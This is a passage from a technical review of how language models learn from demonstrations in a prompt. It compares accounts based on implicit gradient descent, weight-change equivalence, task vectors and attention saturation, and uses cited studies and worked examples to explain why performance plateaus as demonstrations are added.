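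A learned correction suits only the kind of prompt the model was trained on. In the table's setting, the best single step has size N/(N + d + 1), which is 0.32 for ten examples. A model that learned this step size from ten-example prompts and kept using it on longer ones would always leave at least 68% of the error. Training on short prompts, rather than a lack of depth, would cause this plateau, though nobody seems to have looked for it in language models.

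Depth matters again when the inputs vary differently from prompt to prompt, because no single correction suits every prompt. If a model has learned steps suited to unit variance, and one direction in a new prompt has a variance of only 0.3, each layer removes 30% of the remaining error in that direction, so two layers leave 49%. Bordelon and colleagues found that extra layers help in this setting even with unlimited examples. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) also ties the benefit of depth to how the tasks vary.

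Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, proved how many layers a model needs to handle such variety. Let κ be the ratio between the largest and smallest variance the model may encounter. Plain gradient descent needs a number of layers proportional to κ, as *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) explains. Gatmiry and colleagues showed that attention restricted to preconditioned gradient descent needs about √κ layers, and unrestricted linear attention about log κ. For a κ of 10,000, these are about 10,000, 100 and 9 layers, ignoring constant factors. A model with too few layers stays badly wrong on at least one problem, even though the examples determine the answer.

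Trained transformers seem to find better methods than plain gradient descent. The five-layer models of von Oswald and colleagues outperform five steps of plain gradient descent by also transforming the inputs at each layer, which evens out their variances. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports that a single gradient step was the best match for one-layer models, though not a very close one, while deeper models came closer to the exact least-squares solution.

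In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023), 12-layer models improved from layer to layer at the rate of Newton's method, which squares the fraction of error remaining at every step. If 70% of the error remains, four Newton steps reduce it to 49%, 24%, 6% and then 0.3%, while four gradient steps of size 0.3 reduce it to 17%.

Some layers do work other than gradient descent. When von Oswald and colleagues put each input x and its target y in separate tokens, as in ordinary text, a two-layer transformer matched one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer apparently copied each pair into a single token. A language model must do far more processing of its input than this before it could start any regression.

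Even so, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and 30 plain gradient descent steps of size 0.3 would leave 0.002% of the error in a direction with unit variance. Too little depth would matter mainly for features that rarely vary. In a direction with a variance of 0.01, 30 steps of size 1 leave 74% of the error, whereas 470 steps leave less than 1%. If depth limits prompts this way, a prompted model should pick up the general tone of its demonstrations but miss features that only a few of them show, such as how to lay out a table. Fine-tuning should then gradually add those rare features.

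### Whether language models do this

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that real language models learn from prompts by implicit fine-tuning. They too removed the softmax, which splits a head's output into a part from the request and a part from the demonstrations. For a query q, the output becomes

(W₀ + ΔW)q, where ΔW = sum over demonstration tokens of value × keyᵀ

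W₀ is the weight matrix the head would apply without demonstrations. A gradient step on a linear layer changes its weights by a sum of the same form, with error signals in place of the values and the layer's inputs in place of the keys. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients", but the shared form doesn't show that the values point in a direction that reduces any loss.

They tested this on two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They compared prompts of up to 32 demonstrations with one pass of fine-tuning on the same examples, changing only the key and value matrices. Across six classification tasks, prompting got right 86% of the cases that fine-tuning had corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The two methods also moved the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and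 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes.

The high overlap partly reflects how well prompting did. On one sentiment task, the smaller model scored 70.5% without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt. A method that accurate would probably succeed on most of the cases that fine-tuning corrected. The gap in accuracy is also some evidence against the hypothesis, since the same examples raised accuracy far more in the prompt than in training.

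*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar et al., 2023) found a more serious problem with the similarity scores. Networks with random weights, which can't learn from a prompt, scored about as high as the trained model, with 0.09 against the trained model's 0.05 on one task and 0.18 against 0.17 on another. The original measure also rescaled the vectors before subtracting them, which can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Without the rescaling, the trained model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Another measure, based on changes in attention, distinguished trained from untrained models on some tasks but not others.

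Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a model processes a prompt, what happens at each layer depends only on earlier layers, whereas a real gradient carries information back from later ones. They designed a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using that layer's own prediction of the next word. This raised the average similarity to prompting from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

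In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tested how the order of examples affects in-context learning. Order makes no difference to a gradient step on a whole batch, because the step averages over the examples. Reordering eight demonstrations in LLaMA-7B's prompt changed its predictions considerably, and by more than reordering changed the predictions under versions of gradient descent that process examples one at a time. This rules out an exact match with these training methods. It is weaker evidence against a looser version of the hypothesis, because a language model can use only earlier demonstrations when it processes each one, and several layers of gradient steps restricted in this way would also depend on order.

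The weights of real models don't resemble the construction. It requires key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries in LLaMA. It also divides by N, the number of demonstrations, but the weights can't change when someone adds a demonstration. Softmax attention avoids this problem because it averages automatically, but it makes the layer's output a nonlinear function of the scores, so the simple algebra no longer holds exactly.

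The same researchers compared prompting with fine-tuning on one to eight demonstrations and found that prompting was usually more accurate and improved faster. On a news-topic task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. The two methods also favoured different next words when given the same examples.

More recent work extends the analogy but keeps its simplifying assumptions. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, analyse prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and scores for them. They show that attention can combine the answers and scores as a reinforcement-learning algorithm would, but the match is exact only in a simplified model. The regression results show what a transformer can learn when trained on regression, but the tests on language models give little reason to think that ordinary pretraining produces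 the same algorithm.

### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

There is also an exact way to describe a prompt as a change of weights, which doesn't depend on linear attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compare a transformer block that reads the demonstrations with the same block reading only the new request. Let a be the vector that attention passes to the MLP without the demonstrations, and a_C the vector it passes with them. The MLP starts by multiplying this vector by a matrix W. To get the same result without the demonstrations, we need a change ΔW that satisfies

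(W + ΔW)a = W a_C

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves ΔW a = W(a_C − a). Many matrices satisfy this, and the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying this matrix by a produces aᵀa, which cancels ‖a‖² and leaves W(a_C − a), as required. The matrix has rank one because it is a column multiplied by a row, which makes all its rows multiples of a single row.

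For example, suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, with a = (2, 0) and a_C = (2, 1). Then ΔW has a single nonzero entry, 0.5, in the lower left corner. Applied to (2, 0), it adds (0, 1), the same vector the demonstrations contributed. Applied to (0, 2), it adds nothing, so a change calculated for one token can have no effect on another.

In a real block, the attention output also passes straight into the residual stream, so an exact match requires adding a_C − a to the block's output as well. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended the result to every token position and every block, with normalisation placed where common transformers have it. The weight change still has rank one. Innocenti and Achour confirmed the formula on a five-layer transformer trained on regression.

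Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, adapted it to the designs of current language models and tested it on Gemma 3. They prompted the model for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. When they replaced the prompt with the weight changes, the model wrote the same forecast, but they had to recompute the changes for every token. The calculation could also become unstable at low numerical precision.

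### Whether rank one limits steering

The derivation doesn't restrict a_C, so a rank-one change can reproduce the effect of any vector that attention passes to the MLP, as long as a isn't zero. Being limited to rank one would be a severe restriction if one such matrix had to serve every request, but the matrix can change with each request. Any limit on steering must therefore come from the vectors that attention can produce.

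The change also differs between tokens and between blocks. A 300-token reply from a model with 32 blocks involves 9,600 changes, one for each combination of token and block. A single fixed matrix that reproduced all the changes in one block might need a much higher rank than any one of them. Fine-tuning can make a larger change but must use the same new weights for every token.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tested how much of a prompt's effect a fixed change to the model can preserve. They gave Gemma 3 1B an instruction, computed the changes for a set of examples, combined them into one permanent change to each layer, and then removed the instruction.

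| Task | With the instruction | With the fixed change |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting toxic comments (share still toxic) | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| French to English (accuracy) | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital (accuracy) | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented pairs (accuracy) | 100% | 91% |

The fixed change removed toxicity as well as the instruction did, though the rewritten comments were somewhat less similar to the reference versions. It worked much less well for capitals, where each request needs a different fact rather than the same way of answering. These results suggest that a fixed weight change can reproduce most of a prompt's effect on behaviour. However, the experiment used instructions and did not vary the number of demonstrations.

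Dherin and colleagues go further and write the changes from successive tokens as gradient steps. They acknowledge that this is partly algebra, since any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way if each step can have its own loss. In small transformers trained on regression, they found that the implicit changes closely resembled those from real fine-tuning and shrank towards zero as the prompt grew, which is consistent with a plateau. But an implicit change shrinks by definition whenever the attention output stabilizes, and the formula doesn't explain why the output stabilizes. The formula also holds for a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence of learning by itself.

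### What the account implies for behaviour curves

The gradient account predicts the shape of the instruction-following curve and gives a reason why fine-tuning continues to help. It also fits the results on Mistral, where prompting and fine-tuning produced nearly identical first-reply scores with up to 50 demonstrations. Despite the similar scores, the two methods affected the model differently. Prompting altered Mistral's next-token probabilities mainly at the start of an answer, while fine-tuning altered them throughout.

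The persona experiments are harder to reconcile with the gradient-descent account. If attention averages over similar demonstrations, their combined effect should approach a fixed size. But in the steering experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, longer prompts offset moderate steering away from a persona, so the effect of the demonstrations must have kept growing with their number. It could grow if a longer prompt also enlarged the gradient step, for instance if the demonstrations took attention away from other tokens.

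None of these studies measured how style, persona or instruction following changes as the number of demonstrations grows. The regression models were trained on thousands of problems like the ones they were tested on, and Dai and colleagues used at most 32 labelled examples. It is also unclear what the loss would be for a style, since no single y is the right answer to x.

A direct test could use the same base model and SkillMix demonstrations as Zhao and colleagues. Researchers would fine-tune the model on 10, 30, 100 and 200 demonstrations, using the whole set for every step, keeping the step size fixed and saving the model after each step. For each set, they would find the saved model whose next-token probabilities were closest to those of the prompted model. If prompting acts like a fixed number of steps, the best match should come after about the same number of steps for every set. Zhao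 and colleagues' results can't settle this, because their models were also trained for more steps on larger sets. The test should include a network with random weights as a control, as Deutch and colleagues did.

Testing the role of depth requires a separate experiment that compares base models trained on the same text and similar in total size but with different numbers of layers. If the number of steps sets the plateau, the deeper models should level off at higher scores. The Bayesian account doesn't imply this unless the deeper models also learned better concepts in pretraining, which researchers could check by fine-tuning all the models on the same demonstrations.

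## Task vectors: many demonstrations summarised in one direction

Prompting could also plateau because the model condenses its demonstrations into a short internal summary. Twenty answers in the same style may be enough to determine that summary, so a fiftieth would add little. The evidence for such summaries comes from experiments that copy an activation from one run of a model into another.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

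Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the correct answer is "Yellow". They first swapped "Corn" for an unrelated word, "Plum", and recorded the activation vector at the last arrow after one of the middle layers. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the recorded vector. The second prompt had no demonstrations, so any information about the task had to come from that one vector.

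Across 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a capital, models given a task vector instead of demonstrations kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the full prompt. With neither, they reached only 10% to 20%. A task vector could also override demonstrations still in the prompt. When the demonstrations showed how to choose the last item of a list but the vector came from prompts for choosing the first, LLaMA-7B chose the first item 78% of the time.

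Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from individual attention heads. They shuffled the answers in a prompt so that it no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with that head's average output on intact prompts. If this made the right answer much more likely, the head carried information about the task. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they added the average outputs of the ten most influential heads and called the result a function vector.

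Adding this vector to GPT-J raised its accuracy without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5% over six tasks. For Llama-2-70B, with 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The researchers counted only requests that each model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so with the vector instead of the demonstrations, GPT-J failed on more than 40% of requests it had previously answered correctly.

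*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if it performs about as well as the full prompt and better than a prompt with no demonstrations. Steering needs a stricter test, because a vector could make the right word the most likely one and still give it a very different probability than the demonstrations do, which would matter on a persona questionnaire. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that accuracy is not enough and proposes comparing all the next-token probabilities under the vector with those under the demonstrations.

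### Why a summary would stop improving

The argument for a plateau has three premises. Demonstrations change the reply through a summary vector, each demonstration from the same source gives a noisy estimate of that vector, and the model averages the estimates. If a single estimate has variance σ², the average of n independent ones has variance σ²/n, but its expected value stays the same. Suppose that this expected value lies a distance b from the vector that would produce the best behaviour. The expected squared distance from the best vector is then

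b² + σ²/n

With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, this gives:

| Demonstrations | Noise, σ²/n | Fixed part, b² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.250 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.250 | 0.283 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.250 | 0.254 |

Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to ten lowers the total by 0.9, while adding another 240 lowers it by less than 0.1. The curve flattens early and below the ceiling even though every demonstration has equal weight.

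Like the Bayesian and gradient accounts, this one can explain why Zhao and colleagues' scores depended so much on the choice of demonstrations, since better demonstrations give estimates closer to the best vector. If the account is right, different random sets of demonstrations should also give more similar scores as the sets grow. On AlpacaEval, the spread between runs fell from 2.7 points with one demonstration to 0.8 with 50 for Llama, but it was 0.7 at both sizes for Mistral. With only three runs per setting, these figures are too rough to confirm or rule out the predicted trend.

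Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested whether the contributions of separate examples combine in this simple way. They computed a function vector for a whole prompt of three, five or ten examples, and one for each example by letting the final token draw only on that example and the new request. A weighted sum of the separate vectors came very close to the whole-prompt vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. When they put the weighted sum into a prompt without examples, it restored most of the accuracy that the whole-prompt vector did.

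The weights were not always equal. Some prompts mixed ambiguous examples, which fitted two tasks, with clear ones that fitted only one. In one test with ten examples, the three clear ones received 61% of the relevant heads' attention to the examples in the normal model, but only 32% when the researchers stopped the examples from drawing on one another. A few clear examples can therefore outweigh many ambiguous ones. The researchers suggest that redundancy between examples might explain why performance levels off as prompts grow.

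The premise that the expected value stays the same needs correcting. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, measured task vectors for simple operations on letters and lists, mostly in a 7-billion-parameter coding model. Two tasks with the same request start from the same vector when the prompt has no demonstrations. As demonstrations are added, each task's average vector moves in its own direction towards a limit. The remaining distance shrinks roughly as 1/n, and so does the variance. For a simplified one-layer model, the researchers prove that

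average vector after n demonstrations = λ × starting vector + (1 − λ) × limit

where λ also shrinks roughly as 1/n. If λ were 4/(n + 4), for instance, the average would have covered half the distance after 4 demonstrations, 88% after 30 and 98% after 200. The starting vector acts much like a prior that the demonstrations gradually outweigh. The corrected argument still predicts a plateau, because both the noise and the influence of the starting vector fade.

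Jiang and colleagues call the limit the "ideal" task vector, but it is ideal only in the sense that unlimited demonstrations would lead to it. It probably lets the model copy a letter almost perfectly. For instruction following, the height of the plateau depends on how far the limit lies from the vector that would give the best replies, and nobody seems to have measured that distance.

It also matters whether models average the estimates or add them up, since a sum would push harder in the same direction as the prompt grew. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) extracted task vectors from prompts with up to 32 examples. In Gemma 3 models, the vectors usually became shorter and varied less as examples were added, which fits averaging. In some Qwen3 models, they tended to become longer and vary more. Averaging, like implicit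 gradient descent, does not easily explain the persona experiments, in which the demonstrations' total push seems to have kept growing.

### What one vector leaves out

Successful patching shows that one vector is enough for a particular task, but a model with the full prompt may also be using other information. On 12 of Li and colleagues' 14 simple tasks, the vectors improved with more examples about as much as the model itself did. The two exceptions involved counting the colours or fruits in a short list. The models became much better at counting with more examples, but even with 32 examples the vectors recovered less than half of the full prompt's accuracy. The models must therefore have been using information that did not pass through that one vector.

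When a longer answer required several different operations in a row, the vector often supported only the first. The models formed further task vectors at the commas before the later answers, but patching the commas alone did not fully restore the ability. A reply of several paragraphs may therefore depend on a series of summaries. This is compatible with the plateau argument, because each summary could stabilise as demonstrations are added.

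Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found a kind of task that a single vector handles badly. They conjecture that a patched vector works like one demonstration that combines all the original ones. With linear attention, one demonstration can produce only a rank-one matrix, whose outputs are all multiples of the same vector.

A task that runs in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b", requires a matrix W with Wx = y and Wy = x. If W has rank one, x and y are multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W twice has to return x, so c² = 1 and y is either x or −x. A rank-one matrix therefore can't swap two unrelated vectors.

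The researchers tested this prediction on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations:

| Task in both directions | Full prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower case | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense and gerund | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| English and Italian | 70% | 47% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |
| Copying | 100% | 98% |

On the first task, the vector led the model to the right letter but was little better than chance at choosing its case. When the task ran in only one direction, the vector scored 91% one way and 99% the other. Copying and antonyms are the two exceptions the algebra allows, because copying corresponds to y = x and the researchers treat antonyms as roughly y = −x. With four demonstrations, patching a separate vector into every arrow of the prompt raised Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way tasks slightly, from 70.4% to 72.5%.

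The proof covers only linear attention, and later layers of a real model might be able to swap cases if something triggered that operation. A vector recorded after one request may also carry the direction that suited that request. Either way, the full prompt solved the case task perfectly, so the vector's limitation here does not apply to the prompt.

Judging a summary by its total effect can also be misleading. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some candidate function-vector heads support the right answer while others suppress it. Removing the suppressing heads from three Pythia models raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The two groups' effects can nearly cancel, so if both grew stronger with more demonstrations, their total could level off while each was still changing.

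### Testing the idea on behaviour

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one-word answers. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested behaviour as well, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which use contrasting examples to steer activations at every layer.

Function vectors did better on precise tasks, such as giving a synonym or a capital city. In-context vectors did better at making toxic sentences polite and at continuing negative sentences in a positive way. On the continuation task, function vectors shifted the model in the wrong direction. The most influential heads had much less effect on detoxification than on naming capitals, which suggests that such behaviour doesn't depend on a few heads.

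The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers tuned the strength of the in-context vectors and the number of demonstrations used to compute them, but did not tune the function vectors. Adding function vectors to two middle layers instead of one earlier layer improved their results on behaviour by up to 21%. The effect of in-context vectors on sentiment also varied greatly with the demonstrations used to compute them. Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither kind of vector can generally replace a prompt.

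These results are evidence against a summary held by a few heads, but not against averaging. A summary spread over many heads and layers can also be an average, and it would stabilise as demonstrations were added. It might take longer to do so, because more components bring more noise.

*Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* reports the closest test on instruction following. Its method, progressive in-context alignment, keeps the demonstrations in the prompt only while the model writes the first ten tokens of its reply. Meanwhile, it records the early-layer activations of the tokens that separate the request from the reply. It then removes the demonstrations and patches in the recorded activations while the model finishes the reply. The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval for three base models with six demonstrations.

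| What the model had | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 11.7 | 15.2 | 22.6 |
| Recorded activations only | 13.7 | 24.4 | 37.6 |
| Demonstrations for the first ten tokens | 16.2 | 34.9 | 39.7 |
| Demonstrations for the first ten tokens, then activations | 21.6 | 40.2 | 44.3 |
| Demonstrations throughout | 15.0 | 37.6 | 40.4 |

The recorded activations alone gave 85% of the full prompt's gain on Mistral but only 41% on Llama-2-13B. They came from several tokens and many layers, so a single vector would probably have done worse. Much of the shortfall seems to come from the start of the reply. On a safety scale from 1 to 5, Llama-2-13B scored 4.09 with demonstrations throughout and 2.22 with the activations alone. With demonstrations for only the first ten tokens of the reply, it scored 4.01, presumably because a refusal usually begins in the first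 few words.

The combined method beat the full prompt on all three models. Some of that lead may come from fitting the benchmark, since the researchers chose which layers to patch by win rate on AlpacaEval. The method also did badly when asked for lists, such as famous musicians. In those replies, the demonstrations changed the model's probabilities again at the start of each item, so ten tokens of guidance were not enough. The number of demonstrations was fixed for each benchmark, so we can't tell from this study whether the activations stop changing at the point where instruction following plateaus.

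Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations in an exploratory experiment on personas. If demonstrations refine a single direction, a steering vector computed after many of them should work better than one computed from a single question. They computed vectors with up to 128 demonstrations in the prompt and rescaled them all to the length of the single-question vector. The vectors computed with demonstrations steered the model less than the single-question vector did, though their effect grew slightly as demonstrations were added. Before rescaling, the vector became much longer after the first demonstration, and its direction changed abruptly. Bigelow and colleagues do not explain the result.

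Rescaling may be part of the reason. Suppose the single-question vector is (1, 0), where the first number is the part that affects the persona and the second might reflect only the presence of an earlier conversation. With demonstrations in the prompt, the vector might become (1.5, 2). Rescaling it from length 2.5 to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8), which reduces the persona part from 1.5 to 0.6, below its original value of 1. Even so, the abrupt change of direction doesn't fit the idea that demonstrations simply refine the model's starting vector. The slow changes after the first demonstration fit better with gradual convergence.

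### Varied demonstrations and changed weights

Varied demonstrations, such as those in SkillMix, might each add their own direction, so the summary would keep gaining information. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) argues that models can learn several tasks in superposition from one prompt, so a summary may well hold more than one direction.

Averaging limits what this variety can achieve. If one answer in twenty contains a table, the average vector has about 5% of the "table" component, whether the prompt holds 20 demonstrations or 200. Extra demonstrations make the estimate of that component more precise but don't make the component larger. Every reply then gets the same slight push towards tables, although the model should use a table only when the request calls for one. A model could avoid this by giving more weight to the demonstrations with tables when a request needs one. Wang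 and colleagues found that attention to an example depended mostly on how clearly it showed the task, but in some tests it also depended on the new request.

A weight change can affect requests differently because it multiplies each token's activation instead of adding the same vector to all of them. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) when a user asks to compare two phones and (0, 1) when a user asks for a poem, and that one number computed from the activation controls whether the reply contains a table. Adding a fixed vector to the activation changes that number by the same amount for both requests, but adding (1, −1) to the weights that compute it raises the number for the comparison and lowers it for the poem.

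The difference is smaller in a real model, where later layers can respond to the same vector differently. For example, an antonym vector leads to "cold" after "hot" and to "down" after "up". But a vector can only trigger a rule that those layers already contain, whereas training can add a new one. Thousands of demonstrations would include enough examples of each unusual kind of request to learn from, which would explain why fine-tuning keeps improving after the average has stabilised.

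Researchers could test this explanation on SkillMix prompts by recording the activations at the start of the reply for many random sets of 1, 10, 30, 100 and 200 demonstrations. For the explanation to hold, the average activation must stop changing at about the number of demonstrations where MT-Bench scores flatten. Researchers could then patch in an average over hundreds of sets, which would remove almost all the noise. If replies got no better than with thirty ordinary demonstrations, noise would not be causing the plateau. The next step could be to train a vector directly on SkillMix answers. If the trained vector raised scores above the plateau, the demonstrations must be leading the model to the wrong vector. Otherwise, the limit would probably lie in what any single vector can do.

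## How attention divides itself among many demonstrations

An attention head's weights add up to one however long the prompt is, so new demonstrations can only gain weight that other tokens lose.

Adding demonstrations has two effects on attention that are easy to confuse. In saturation, the demonstrations together hold nearly all the attention weight, so adding more can hardly raise their total. In dispersion, the weight on any single token shrinks towards zero. These terms are not standard, and *SSA* (2025) uses "softmax saturation" for almost the opposite case, in which one token gets nearly all the weight.

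### How the demonstrations' total share saturates

For a single head, raise e to the power of each token's score, then add up the results separately for the demonstrations (D) and for the rest of the prompt (R), which includes the new request. The demonstrations' share of the attention is

share = D / (D + R)

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Focused Large Language Models are Stable Many-Shot Learners*, write the head's output as

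output = share × demonstration average + (1 − share) × average of the rest

Each average is taken over value vectors, weighted by attention within its own group. Compared with a prompt that has no demonstrations, the output therefore moves by

push = share × (demonstration average − average of the rest)

The demonstrations' share of attention can't exceed one, so they can't shift the attention output by more than the difference between their average value vector and that of the other tokens. If the formality component of the demonstrations' value vectors never exceeds 1.2, adding more such demonstrations can't raise the average above 1.2.

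Now suppose that all demonstrations have the same length and scores, and that the rest of the prompt weighs as much as 10 of them. The share of n demonstrations is n/(n + 10), and the next one raises it by

(n + 1)/(n + 11) − n/(n + 10) = 10 / [(n + 10)(n + 11)]

| Demonstrations | Total share | Share of each one | Rise in total from one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9.1% | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 50% | 5.0% | 2.4 points |
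| 30 | 75% | 2.5% | 0.6 points |
| 90 | 90% | 1.0% | 0.1 points |
| 190 | 95% | 0.5% | 0.02 points |

The 91st demonstration gets about 1% of the attention, but nine tenths of that is taken from earlier demonstrations, which were already steering the model in the same direction.

Once the rest of the prompt has negligible weight, repeating the demonstrations no longer changes attention's output. Yu and Ha (2026) point out in *What Softmax Throws Away* that repeating every token r times multiplies both the weighted sum of values and the total it is divided by, so r cancels. They changed the divisor so that repetition makes the output larger, by a factor of about 1.5 for 100 copies at their default setting. This improved predictions in 11 of 12 comparisons in models that predict new links in a changing network. Ordinary attention had apparently discarded useful information about quantity, though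 these were not chat models.

The figure of 10 demonstrations is invented, and the true figure could be much larger. Many heads put most of their weight on the first few tokens of a prompt when nothing else seems relevant, a pattern known as an attention sink. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of its context. If 30 demonstrations received 13.5% of the attention, the rest of the prompt would carry as much weight as 192 demonstrations. The demonstrations' share would then reach 57% at 250 demonstrations and still be rising steadily.

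Saturation can also do harm, because attention shifts from the new request to the demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues tested LongChat-7B on a task that involves counting the letter A and found that attention to each token of the request fell as they added demonstrations. Even adding blank spaces to 100 demonstrations reduced both attention to the request and accuracy.

Their remedy removes the lowest-scoring demonstration tokens and processes the demonstrations in batches, each alongside the request. The request effectively counts once per batch, so its share of attention stops falling as batches are added. This raised the average score by 3.3 points across three models and five accuracy benchmarks. Accuracy also kept improving with more demonstrations even though their total share of attention no longer grew, so on these tasks the extra examples must have helped through their content. *MateICL*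 (2025) also gives the request more weight as demonstrations are added, but neither method has a published curve for style or persona.

### Why a single token loses its share

Dispersion follows from the same division. Suppose the highest-scoring token leads every other token by at most Δ. Its weight can then be no more than

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

where n is now the number of tokens. For a lead of 5, e^Δ is about 148:

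| Tokens in the prompt | Largest possible weight of the top token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% |

A model could escape this limit if the gaps between its attention scores grew with the length of the prompt. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that they can't grow indefinitely. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors lie in a bounded region. Attention averages vectors, and the MLPs are continuous functions, so the vectors stay bounded at every layer. The scores are products of these vectors, so they are bounded too. Once the prompt is long enough, every token's weight therefore falls towards zero, roughly in inverse proportion to the prompt's length.

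Diluting the attention on a high-scoring token may take a longer prompt than anyone uses in practice. On about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, so a lead of 5 is realistic for a typical head. But the widest gap in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and a token with that lead could hold up to 95% of the attention in a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

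Veličković and colleagues trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found dispersion in a language model with 0.6 billion weights. They had trained it to name the document in its prompt that answers a question. With 500 documents, the right one supplied 91% of one layer's attention output, measured by vector length. With 10,000 documents, it supplied 1%, though the total output shrank by only 36%. Irrelevant documents made up the difference, and the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

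The division of attention was only part of the problem, because the scores also became less reliable as the number of documents grew. At least one head in that layer gave the right document the highest score for 33% of questions with 5,000 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000.

### What sharper attention recovers

Most remedies widen the gaps between scores in long prompts. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) introduced Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies every score by s × log n, where each head learns its own s. This turns e^Δ into n^(sΔ), which outgrows n when sΔ exceeds 1. With s at 0.43 and a lead Δ of 5, the top token among 1,000 keeps more than 99.9% of the weight, compared with 13% under standard softmax.

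Nakanishi trained small models on texts of 1,024 tokens. Those with Scalable-Softmax could find a number hidden in a text about ten times as long, while the ordinary model could do so only in short texts. Switching to Scalable-Softmax after pretraining recovered only part of the benefit. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) also found that Scalable-Softmax helped with longer texts under nearly every method tested for representing word order.

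Gollapudi and colleagues found that Scalable-Softmax raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Letting only the 256 highest-scoring documents into the later layers raised it to 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built from the same base. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that restricting softmax to a fixed number k of tokens prevents dispersion, because the weight can never spread over more than k of them.

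Another approach gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. In its simplest form, it subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights sum to one. Scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 then become weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and adding more tokens with a score of 0 would not change the other weights. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) combined a softer version with learned scaling. They trained small models to look up paired items in sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on sequences 1,024 times as long. Their method reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 26.7% for Scalable-Softmax and 3.0% for ordinary softmax. But on sorting, every method scored zero at eight times the training length.

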